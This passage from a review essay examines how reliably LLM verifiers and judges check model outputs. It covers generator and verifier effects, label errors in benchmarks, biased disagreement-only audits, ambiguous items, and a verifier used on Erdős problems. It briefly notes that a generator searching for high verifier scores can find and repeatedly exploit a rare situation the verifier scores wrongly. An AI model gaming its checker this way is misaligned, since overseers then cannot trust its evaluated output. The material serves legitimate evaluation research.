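CRED varies the verifier, while Zhou and colleagues varied both the generator and the verifier, using the same 15 models in each role. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. They tested the models on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

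Each generator attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers drew eight attempts from each set for the verifiers to judge, four right and four wrong where possible. They defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate of all 15 models, and divided the problems into four equal groups from hardest to easiest. This design let them separate three influences on the verdict.

Verifiers accepted more correct answers as problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. This is likely because a verifier often solves the problem itself, and when it gets a hard problem wrong, it judges a correct answer to be wrong.

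As generators improved, verifiers caught a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of their correct ones. A strong model's mistake is more likely to appear in an otherwise sound argument, whereas a weak model might contradict itself from one line to the next.

The verifier's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where verification improved roughly linearly with that ability. On easy problems, extra ability helped little, and on hard ones a threshold limited the gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger verifiers alone can't overcome some basic difficulties of verification.

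These patterns can help identify where a smaller model could replace a larger one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of a 9-billion-parameter generator and a related 27-billion-parameter one, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%. The smaller generator made more mistakes, but GPT-4o could catch more of them. In other cases, GPT-4o offered so little benefit that a 7-billion-parameter verifier could have replaced it.

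The conclusion about stronger verifiers now looks too broad. The best verifier in the study was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and CRED shows how much recall has risen since the first reasoning models. The stronger verifiers that Rajput and colleagues tried also accepted far fewer wrong answers, although at least one rejected many more answers overall. The finding about generators has held up better. Comparisons by Rajput and colleagues and by Iyengar show the same trend, though both used fairly old generators.

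### How wrong labels imitate strong generators

Mistakes in the test could account for part of the generator effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a weak and a strong generator both answer those ten questions correctly. On the other 990 questions, the weak generator makes 390 mistakes and the strong one makes 20.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 390 | 20 |
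| Correct answers recorded as mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded mistakes | 400 | 30 |
| Share of recorded mistakes that a perfect verifier accepts | 2.5% | 33% |

If 1% of each generator's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would seem to miss a third of the strong generator's mistakes and hardly any of the weak one's. The strong generator makes so few real mistakes that wrong labels account for a much larger share of its recorded mistakes.

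Differences this large probably don't explain all of the results, because most generators in the study made many real mistakes. But the problem gets worse as generators improve. For a generator that is right 98% of the time, researchers need to recheck nearly every recorded mistake to measure how many of its real mistakes a verifier accepts.

### Models that check their relatives

A capable verifier may still be a poor choice for checking its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from different families. Their main comparison used 21 instruction-tuned models as verifiers.

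Larger verifiers were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers. Size had a less consistent effect on how many wrong answers they accepted, though larger verifiers often accepted more. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers when checking their own work or that of another model in the same family, but slightly fewer when checking work from a different family.

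A larger model can therefore score higher overall and still be a worse choice for a developer worried about wrongful acceptances.

To compare pairs of models, Lu and colleagues used a measure called verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The verifier with a balanced accuracy of 92.5% in the table near the start has a gain of about 9 points when 10% of outputs are wrong and about 41 points when 90% are wrong. To test whether this measure predicts improvement in practice, Lu and colleagues let generators retry up to ten times until a verifier accepted an answer. They did this for all 144 pairings of 12 models, and the measured improvement followed the predicted gain.

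Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. They also shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike. Some models may gain little from verification because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

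In this comparison, some of the advantage of checking another family's work may come from checking weaker work. Gain can never exceed the generator's error rate, so a strong model that checks itself has few mistakes to remove. When the same model checks other families, it meets many weaker generators, whose mistakes are more numerous and, if Zhou and colleagues are right, easier to catch. A fairer test would have each model check itself and an equally accurate model from another family, on problems where both make mistakes.

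### Better answers with explanations that mislead

Many verifiers read the generator's explanation along with its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that explanations from more accurate models often made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones than explanations from less accurate models did.

Three small LLMs served as raters. Each rater first judged an answer without seeing the explanation, then judged it again with the explanation. The answers were sorted into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first verdict was correct. The final score is the share of correct verdicts in the second round, averaged over the four groups. As with balanced accuracy, a rater that accepts everything scores 0.5.

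Across five benchmarks, the most accurate of seven generators tended to rank among the lowest on this score, while the weakest, such as OLMo2-7B, often ranked highest. The difference came mainly from wrong answers.

Training had a similar effect within one model. Zhu and colleagues looked at Tulu3.1-8B's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had accepted before seeing an explanation. After the model was trained on example answers, its explanations led the raters to reject 71.7% of these wrong answers. After further training on people's preferences between answers, the figure was 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the further training makes every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

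A simpler reason for part of the difference between models is that strong generators fail on harder questions, where a wrong answer is difficult to catch with any explanation. Sorting answers by the first verdict corrects for some of this, but only roughly. The groups can also be very small. A model that gets 95% of 200 questions right makes ten mistakes, which determine half its score.

In a companion study, 19 students judged 40 mathematics answers. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four verdicts out of 152, which is too small to show that explanations did harm, and there is no sign that they helped.

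Comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out inconsistencies helped, as did adding the results of an outside fact-check. Both changes gave the rater information that the original explanation lacked. Rewriting the explanations in another style didn't help, nor did adding words that expressed the right degree of confidence.

### Eighteen judges with different weak points

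More recent models have been strong but uneven verifiers in agent tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 items, each with an agent's work and one requirement to check. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens, or the record of a coding session, averaging about 49,000.

In one example, an assistant was not allowed to reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response as an appropriate refusal, but human annotators failed it because it disclosed the rule.

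On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy, 94.7%, and nine of the 18 models scored above 90%. The models differed more clearly on coding sessions. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the models.

| Verifier | Requested outcome | Planning | Tool use | Rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
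| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 80.8 |

A different model led each of the four categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-best score on planning but was close to the bottom on tool use. GPT-5.4 led on coding sessions but scored 86.4% on the logic of research reports, compared with Gemini's 95.7%.

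Small differences in this table may be due to chance. In a category of 100 items, half of them satisfied, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. Assigning each category to its best model would raise the average only from 89.4% to about 89.8%.

Using a newer model raised scores much more than using a larger one. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 51.6% on research reports, barely above chance, while Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model of similar size, scored 88.1%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 9 billion to 122 billion parameters added only 1.2 points on reports and 3.4 on coding sessions.

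The best models are also close to the limit of what these labels can measure. Peng and colleagues report average human scores of 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding sessions, about the same as the best models. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently, and the researchers rechecked only the 9.6% on which the groups disagreed, so any mistake that both groups made remained in the labels.

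### Different profiles can hide shared mistakes

These uneven scores are consistent with Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, because verifiers with different scores can still make many of the same mistakes. Suppose one verifier misses 10 of 100 items and another misses 20, including the same 10. Their scores differ by 10 points, yet the second verifier catches nothing the first one missed. To find out whether verifiers share mistakes, researchers have to compare their verdicts item by item.

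The tasks may still produce different kinds of mistakes. Kohli's judges compared two sentences, so they all saw the full evidence, and many of their shared errors involved the meaning of "contradiction". In a coding record of 49,000 tokens, a verifier can fail by overlooking one line that another model may well notice. When Sun, Chen and colleagues swapped in a stronger model, it corrected mistakes in finding evidence but still made some of the same mistakes about what the task meant, which fits this account.

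The labels also differ. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify and settled disagreements about the rest, whereas Kohli kept the disputed questions. When a question has no clear answer, models trained on similar text may all choose a reading that conflicts with the label, and the test counts this as a shared mistake.

Kohli's result is also compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers do better when the generator comes from a different model family. Lu and colleagues asked whether a verifier repeats the generator's mistakes, while Kohli asked whether verifiers repeat one another's. Two verifiers from different companies could each catch most of the mistakes made by a third company's model and miss the same remaining ones.

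Peng and colleagues have released their data, so a direct comparison would be easy. Anyone who runs the 18 models can calculate the correlation between their errors on each item, then repeat the calculation after experts have rechecked the items that most models got wrong. If the correlation stays near Kohli's 0.39, long records don't make verifiers more independent. If it falls sharply after the recheck, wrong labels caused much of the correlation.

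### A moving target

All these tests score verifiers on a fixed collection of outputs. In practice, verifiers check the work of current generators, which are also improving. If stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch, verifiers can score higher on the fixed tests every year and still miss the same share of mistakes in current generators' work.

The table below illustrates this with invented figures for the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts.

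| | 2024 generator | 2025 generator | 2026 generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 verifier | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 2025 verifier | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 2026 verifier | 5% | 15% | 30% |

On a test built from the 2024 generator's outputs, wrongful acceptances fall from 30% to 5%, but a developer who always pairs the newest generator with the newest verifier sees 30% every year. The CRED results are like the first column, in that newer verifiers find more of a set of known errors. They can't show whether verifiers are also finding a growing share of the errors that the newest generators make.

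If a verifier accepts a constant share of a generator's mistakes, it accepts fewer wrong outputs when the generator makes fewer mistakes. For example, if a generator is wrong 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 30% of its mistakes, 6% of all outputs are wrong and accepted. If a newer generator is wrong only 2% of the time on the same tasks, this falls to 0.6%. The benefit disappears if people give the newer generator harder tasks, on which it is wrong 20% of the time again.

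The gap can widen further when a generator learns from the verifier. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes between candidates produced without access to the verifier's scores and candidates found by searching for high scores. Mistakes tend to average out in the first case, but in the second, the search can find one rare situation that the verifier scores wrongly and return to it repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to a verifier's reliability during training, and recommend testing the verifier on outputs from the generator being trained.

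Researchers could measure the gap by filling in the table with real models. Zhou and colleagues' grid has the right form, but it would need generators and verifiers released on several dates, with every verifier checking every generator. Verifiers may improve down each column while the diagonal, which pairs models from the same date, stays level. Only a falling diagonal would mean that verifiers are improving faster than the generators they have to check.

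The grid would need two sets of tasks. The first would be the same for every generator, to show how many wrong outputs the verifier accepts as generators improve. The second would match difficulty to each generator's ability, so that all generators fail about equally often and the comparison includes the harder work that people give to better models. The errors should be the generators' own, because planted errors would be equally subtle whichever generator was tested.

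Experts should label all the outputs by the same method, without knowing which model wrote them or what any verifier decided. They also need to recheck the strongest generators' recorded mistakes especially carefully, because a few wrong labels in those cells of the grid could be mistaken for verifier errors.

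## Audits of the reference answers

Even a perfect verifier scores only 95% if 5% of the reference labels are wrong. If successive models level off near 95%, researchers could easily mistake the label errors for a limit on verifier accuracy.

### How wrong labels create an apparent floor

Let v be the verifier's true error rate, e the share of labels that are wrong, and d the share of items on which verdict and label disagree. When there are only two possible verdicts, they disagree if exactly one of them is wrong. If the verifier's mistakes are independent of the label mistakes, then

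d = v(1 − e) + e(1 − v)

Here v(1 − e) is the share of items on which only the verifier is wrong, and e(1 − v) is the share on which only the label is wrong. With 5% of labels wrong, the formula gives these results:

| True error | Measured error | Share of measured errors in which the verifier was right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% |
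| 0% | 5% | 100% |

A developer who cuts a verifier's true error from 10% to 2% will see the measured error fall only by about half.

Wrong labels matter less when comparing models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about the running time and memory use of programs, points out that a wrong label affects every model, so it lowers all the scores together and largely cancels out in a ranking. By the formula above, 5% label error shrinks the gap between two verifiers by only a tenth. But label errors don't cancel out in a claim about an error floor, because that claim is about the distance to a perfect score.

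### When verifier and label share mistakes

The assumption that annotators and verifiers make errors independently is a strong one. A misleading sentence can fool both an annotator and an LLM, and a verifier that sees the reference answer can copy the mistakes in it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had LLMs look for errors in worked solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. In one test, they gave the verifiers solutions with wrong final answers and said those answers were certified as correct. The verifiers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the correct answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no reference answer.

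Reference answers can also be wrong without any tampering. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

If b is the share of items on which verifier and label are both wrong, then d = v + e − 2b. Since b can't be negative or larger than either v or e, the true error must lie in the range

|d − e| ≤ v ≤ d + e

If a verifier disagrees with 8% of the labels and 5% of the labels are wrong, its true error could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. It is 3% if the verifier avoids every label mistake, and 13% if it repeats them all and adds 8% of its own. Assuming that the verifier's errors are independent of the label errors would give 3.3%, close to the low end. Testing more items of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the label errors and not from sampling.

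The bounds also apply to scores that look too good. A verifier that disagrees with only 2% of these labels must be wrong on at least 3% of items, because it agrees with at least three in five of the wrong labels.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they must judge a new test against an imperfect one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of their methods, includes one that gives upper and lower bounds on a test's accuracy instead of a single figure.

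### Perfect verifiers that seem to share every mistake

Suppose a researcher scores two perfect verifiers against the same partly wrong labels. Both appear wrong on exactly the mislabeled items, so their errors have a measured correlation of 1, although neither verifier has made a mistake.

Real verifiers also make mistakes of their own. If two verifiers have the same true error rate, and all their mistakes are independent of each other and of the label mistakes, the measured correlation is

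φ = e(1 − e)(1 − 2v)² / (d(1 − d))

With 5% label error, the false correlation is 0.25 for verifiers that are wrong 10% of the time, 0.45 at 5% and 0.69 at 2%. It grows as the verifiers improve because wrong labels make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes. A study could therefore find that better models have more correlated errors even if they share none.

The effect is much smaller for less accurate judges. The nine judges that Kohli tested disagreed with the labels on roughly 30% of questions. A similar calculation for three possible answers shows that about a fifth of the labels would have to be wrong to produce the measured correlation of 0.39, so plain label errors probably explain only part of the correlation.

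When judges agree with each other unexpectedly often, the labels may be wrong or the judges may share a bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with the labels. The paper lists several possible reasons, including overly literal reading, shared habits from training, and disagreement among the human raters, and concludes that its data can't separate them. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, updates both the probability that the current label is right and the probability that the judges share a bias as new verdicts arrive, so unanimous judges don't automatically prove a label right or wrong.

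### What reviewers found when models disputed the labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 test sets for fact verification, in which a verifier decides whether a document supports a statement. (Their paper is also called *Verifying the Verifiers*, but is unrelated to the study of economics papers.) Four LLMs judged each item, and at least one disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. Three LLM judges then assessed the reasoning behind the disputed verdicts. The researchers kept the 344 items whose reasoning satisfied all three, and two people reviewed each of these.

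The reviewers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models. Wrong labels and ambiguous items make up about 16% of the 1,749 items. The true share is probably higher, since nobody reviewed the other 1,405. An LLM had already removed about 42% of the original collection because the statements seemed ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" is undefined.

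Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second place to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models. Label errors leave a ranking unchanged only if every model reproduces them about equally often, and these models did not. On the ambiguous items, MiniCheck scored 30.9 out of 100 against the original labels, while o1 scored 9.4.

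However, the audit may have favoured models like o1. Reviewers saw a label only if a large LLM had disputed it convincingly, so the audit could not find labelling mistakes that all four LLMs also made. Seo and colleagues left those four LLMs out of the ranking to avoid bias, but other large models probably dispute many of the same labels.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash searched each summary for claims that the article didn't support. Two of the researchers then reviewed conflicts between the models' findings and the existing labels, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Where the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C (15 of 21) and 87%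 in SummEval (55 of 63).

Correcting the QAGS-C labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and removed more than two thirds of its apparent errors. Some of the SummEval conflicts may come from its labeling rule. A summary counts as consistent with its article only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, so a single 4 changes the label.

One rule in the review favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a majority vote of the two reviewers, the two models and the original label. So if both models opposed the label and the reviewers were split, the models' verdict prevailed. The reviewers initially disagreed on only 5 conflicts in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, so the rule can have affected only a minority of the results.

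In cybersecurity, models' disagreement with a label was a much weaker sign that the label was wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the label. An automatic verifier with access to search results checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 labels as wrong (23.8%) and classified 653 flags as false alarms. The 23.8% applies only to flagged questions, not to the benchmarks as a whole, and it depends on the verifier's accuracy.

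### Real differences behind similar scores

The most informative audit compares two verifiers on three benchmarks, and it supports the labels on one but not on another. It comes from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which studied JEV, a fast and cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The paper compared JEV with 16 other judges, including four generations of OpenAI models run at a low reasoning setting. In RewardBench and JudgeBench, the judge chooses the better of two responses, and JudgeBench focuses on difficult questions of correctness. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

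| Judge | RewardBench (1,500 items) | JudgeBench (350) | HaluEval (3,000) | All 4,850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 90.9% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 88.3% |

HaluEval supplies more than 60% of the items, so the pooled score depends mainly on it. On that score, the four OpenAI models are within about a point of each other, with an apparent floor near 9% error. On JudgeBench, however, accuracy rose by 4.2 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

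Li and colleagues then audited the labels on a subset of 990 items. A member of the team reviewed all 163 items on which JEV or GPT-6 disagreed with the label, and 20 control items on which both agreed with it. The reviewer didn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts.

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the subset | 400 | 350 | 240 |
| **JEV and GPT-6 disagreed** | 29 | 69 | 10 |
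| Reviewer sided with GPT-6 | 17 | 57 | 8 |
| Reviewer sided with JEV | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewer found no clear answer | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| **JEV and GPT-6 agreed against the label** | 14 | 15 | 26 |
| Reviewer sided with the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewer sided with the judges | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Reviewer found no clear answer | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-6's lead under the original labels | 1.3 points | 14.6 points | −0.8 points |
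| GPT-6's lead under the reviewer's verdicts | 3.0 points | 16.0 points | 2.5 points |

JEV's lower score on JudgeBench is not due to wrong labels. When the two judges gave different verdicts there, the reviewer backed GPT-6 57 times and JEV only once, with 11 items left undecided, so the original labels slightly understated GPT-6's lead.

Most of the apparent errors on HaluEval were label errors. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3% (4 mistakes) and JEV's from 87.5% to 95.8% (10 mistakes), which put GPT-6 ahead of JEV.

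The HaluEval counts also show how much false correlation wrong labels can create. The correlation between the two judges' errors works out at 0.82 under the original labels and about 0.30 under the corrected ones. The second figure is imprecise because few errors remain, and it would change if the judges and the labels shared mistakes that nobody reviewed.

This audit doesn't show that GPT-6 is a better judge than GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, because all the disputed items were ones on which GPT-6 and JEV differed. The OpenAI models' similar scores on HaluEval could hide real improvement, or there may have been none. The review also had only one complete human pass. Claude Fable 5.1 did the second, and an author settled the 39 items on which the two differed. On the controls, the human verdict matched the label for 18 of 20 items and was undecided on the other two, but 20 items are too few to rule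 out mistakes in a tenth of the agreements.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), too, labels account for little of the error. The paper used a second labeller to check the labels for a small model called Laya. On average, only 15 of Laya's 140 errors were on items where the two labellers disagreed. On the other 89%, the labellers agreed with each other and not with Laya. As with the JEV audit, this check can't find mistakes that both labellers share.

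### The bias of auditing only disagreements

Most of these audits reviewed only items where a model's output disagreed with the label. This uses reviewers' time well but can't give an unbiased error rate.

Suppose a verifier and the labels disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, and experts who review only those 100 find that the verifier was right on 60. The verifier's error rate seems to fall from 10% to 4%. But if the verifier and the label are both wrong on 3% of the other 900 items, the verifier has made another 27 errors, and its true error rate is 6.7%. Those 27 items also raise the label error rate from the 6% found in the audit to 8.7%.

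Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it to evaluate DNA tests for infections when the older tests available for comparison were unreliable. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (2001) called it biased and unscientific. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, advises against using it to estimate a test's accuracy.

In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of these. A definitive test of the other 9 patients agrees with the new test on 8. Changing the older test's results for those 8 patients to match the definitive ones raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, which suggests that the new test is wrong about only 1 patient. It is actually wrong about 8, because the 7 errors shared by both tests remain uncorrected. The new test detects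 86.3% of the people who have the condition, compared with the 97.8% calculated from the revised results.

Relabelling only the cases on which a new test and the reference test disagree can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so apparent agreement can only stay the same or rise. Even deciding those labels by coin flip would make the new test look better. According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a definitive standard and a check of at least some of the cases on which the two tests agree.

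A study can report a retest of disputed results without changing the original ones. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a third test of 86 results on which the new system and the comparison test disagreed. The third test matched the new system on 55 and the comparison test on 31. Because the third test could also be wrong, the researchers left all the original results unchanged.

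The same bias appears when an LLM helps choose which labels to review. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) divided chatbots' answers to medical questions into short sections and had people check them for factual errors. GPT-5 then checked the same sections. The annotators all agreed on 1,339 sections, and marked only six of these as containing an error. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but it also flagged so many other sections that only 2% of its flags matched the annotators' labels.

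Medical experts reviewed the disputed sections and found that most of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were errors that the annotators had missed. GPT-5 had appeared useless on the original labels, but on the revised labels 90% of its flags were correct and it found 71% of the errors. A single annotator found 21% on average.

Those revised figures apply to the GPT-5 run that helped choose the sections for review. When Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge again and scored it against the same labels, both its precision and the share of errors it found were lower. If a new run flags a real error that nobody has reviewed, that flag is scored as a false alarm. Errors that only the earlier run found count as misses for the new run.

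Checking a sample of the agreements corrects for this, and the sample can be fairly small. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) did this for a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of LLM review had agreed on whether the materials for 1,400 tasks were consistent. Two people then independently reviewed 90 of these tasks without seeing the earlier labels, with extra tasks drawn from the categories in which the LLMs had reported a problem. They changed two labels. Adjusted for the sampling, that is an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. The paper warns that the true rate could be higher, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

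A rate this low would add only about 8 errors to the 40 already counted in the earlier example. But we can't assume the same rate for another test, where a verifier and its labels may share many more mistakes.

### Reviewers who read the model's reasons

A model's explanation may help reviewers notice something they would have missed, or it may persuade them of something false. Atasoy and colleagues gave their reviewers the original label, both models' reasons and the passages the models had marked. Seo and colleagues asked reviewers whether a model's reasoning was correct. In both audits, some verdicts in the models' favour may therefore come from persuasive writing. Rosset and colleagues' annotators revised many of their judgements after reading the verifier's reasoning.

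Cecil and Freedman had medical experts give a first verdict before reading any comments from the annotators or GPT-5, then let them revise it. Some experts who had initially seen no error, or had wanted to do more research, reported an error after reading the comments. The researchers intended the comments to help, but acknowledge that a convincing and incorrect comment could mislead an expert. Experts had already reported a major error in 35% of cases on the first verdict, so persuasion can't explain all the errors experts reported that annotators had missed.

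Li and colleagues hid the two model judges' verdicts from their reviewer, who still agreed with the judges on 24 of the 26 HaluEval items where both disagreed with the label. This is the best evidence that models can correctly identify many wrong labels. It doesn't measure how much the explanations influenced reviewers in the other studies, which used different items and reviewers.

When an answer can be calculated, reviewers can recalculate it without seeing either of the competing answers. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), three physicians recalculated the answers to the 50 medical questions on which the original labels and a set of new ones differed most. This is a fair way to decide between the two sets on those questions, but it can't show how many labels in the whole benchmark are wrong, because the sample includes only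 the largest differences.

### Questions without a single right answer

Some questions have no single correct label, so relabeling cannot fix them. Seo and colleagues found more ambiguous items than wrong labels in their audit. The most common reason for the ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document. In other cases, a phrase had two meanings, or the verdict depended on outside knowledge or on how exact a number had to be. In one example, a verifier assumed that "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have ruled that the document did not support the statement.

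These items also limit the score of a perfect verifier. If the labels on the ambiguous items, 9.1% of the set, match the verifier's reading half the time, it loses about 4.5 points on those items and another 6.7 on the wrong labels, so it scores about 89% on the original set. Correcting the wrong labels would raise this to about 95%, but going further would require removing the ambiguous items or scoring them differently.

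The size of this limit depends on how a test produces its labels. If 70% of annotators would answer yes to a question and the label comes from one annotator, a verifier can match it at most 70% of the time on average. If the label is the majority answer of 100 annotators, as in Kohli's main test, a verifier that can predict the majority could match it nearly every time. But it would then be predicting opinion, and the minority might still have a reasonable case.

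Many annotations per item also make it easier to tell wrong labels from unclear questions. If 97 of 100 annotators choose one answer and the test records another, the label is probably wrong. If they split 52 to 48, the question is probably unclear. One annotation per item isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Even experts disagree about what counts as an error. When two medical experts reviewed the same section for Cecil and Freedman, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. These sections were disputed, so they were probably harder than average, but their labels also most needed an expert decision.

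A technical question can look precise and still be ambiguous. One of the physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined is about metal fatigue and requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. If a verifier correctly accepts an answer based on 1 million, the test counts it as a wrongful acceptance.

Reviewers can record such cases if the form allows it. Li and colleagues let their reviewers mark both responses or neither as acceptable, or decline to decide, and 36 of the 183 final verdicts were of these three kinds. On JudgeBench, these verdicts covered 10 of the 15 items on which JEV and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the label. If the reviewers had been forced to choose one response, each of those 10 items would have counted as either a wrong label or a mistake by both judges.

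Sometimes the correct answer is clear, but the label covers only the final answer while the verdict also covers the reasoning. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied, 24 reached the correct answer but contained an error in the reasoning. A test that labels only final answers would count all 24 as correct, so a verifier that rejected them after finding every reasoning error would have a wrongful rejection rate of 15.6% and a balanced accuracy of 92.2%. For a user who needs only the answer, those rejections would be real mistakes, especially since only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer.

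A faulty question can also make a sound solution look suspicious. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used LLMs to find solutions that reached correct answers to science questions through illegitimate shortcuts. Experts checked a sample and found that about 3% of the questions had wrong reference answers or impossible conditions. In two cases, the LLM auditor wrongly reported a shortcut when the solver was trying to solve an impossible problem.

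## Verifiers in use: hard problems, training and human review

Label audits make a test score more accurate, but the score still applies only to the outputs in the test. A developer may then use the verifier on problems that the generator almost never solves, or train the generator to produce outputs that the verifier accepts. If a person makes the final decision, they may have read an AI's answer first. Any of these can raise the error rate of a verifier that did well on the test.

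### A verifier on 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 that the site listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) had too small a team to grade every response, so they used Aletheia's own verifier to choose which to read. The verifier passed 212 responses. The mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

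| Grade | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier may have been fairly good, even though more than two thirds of the responses it passed for grading were flawed. If all 488 responses that it did not pass were wrong, it caught 488 of 625 wrong responses, or 78%, and its balanced accuracy was 89%. On the same assumption, only about one response in eleven was correct to begin with, and this low base rate explains why most of the responses it passed were flawed. This is the best case for the verifier, because any correct proof among the 488 would lower both percentages. Feng and colleagues report no grades for those responses, so the rate of wrongful rejection is unknown.

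The human grades are also uncertain. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to narrow the candidates to 27 for the specialists.

The 50 proofs in the middle row are mathematically valid. Some problems were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's writings, which made them too easy. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one, because nobody had given it the site's conventions. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's statement accurately and Aletheia solved it, but outside experts found that Erdős's own formulation was flawed. A more capable verifier with the same information might well pass these proofs again, and a formal proof checker would pass them too.

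Of the 13 useful answers, eight matched solutions already in the literature. The other five seemed new, although three solved only part of a problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four new answers.

### Later results on research mathematics

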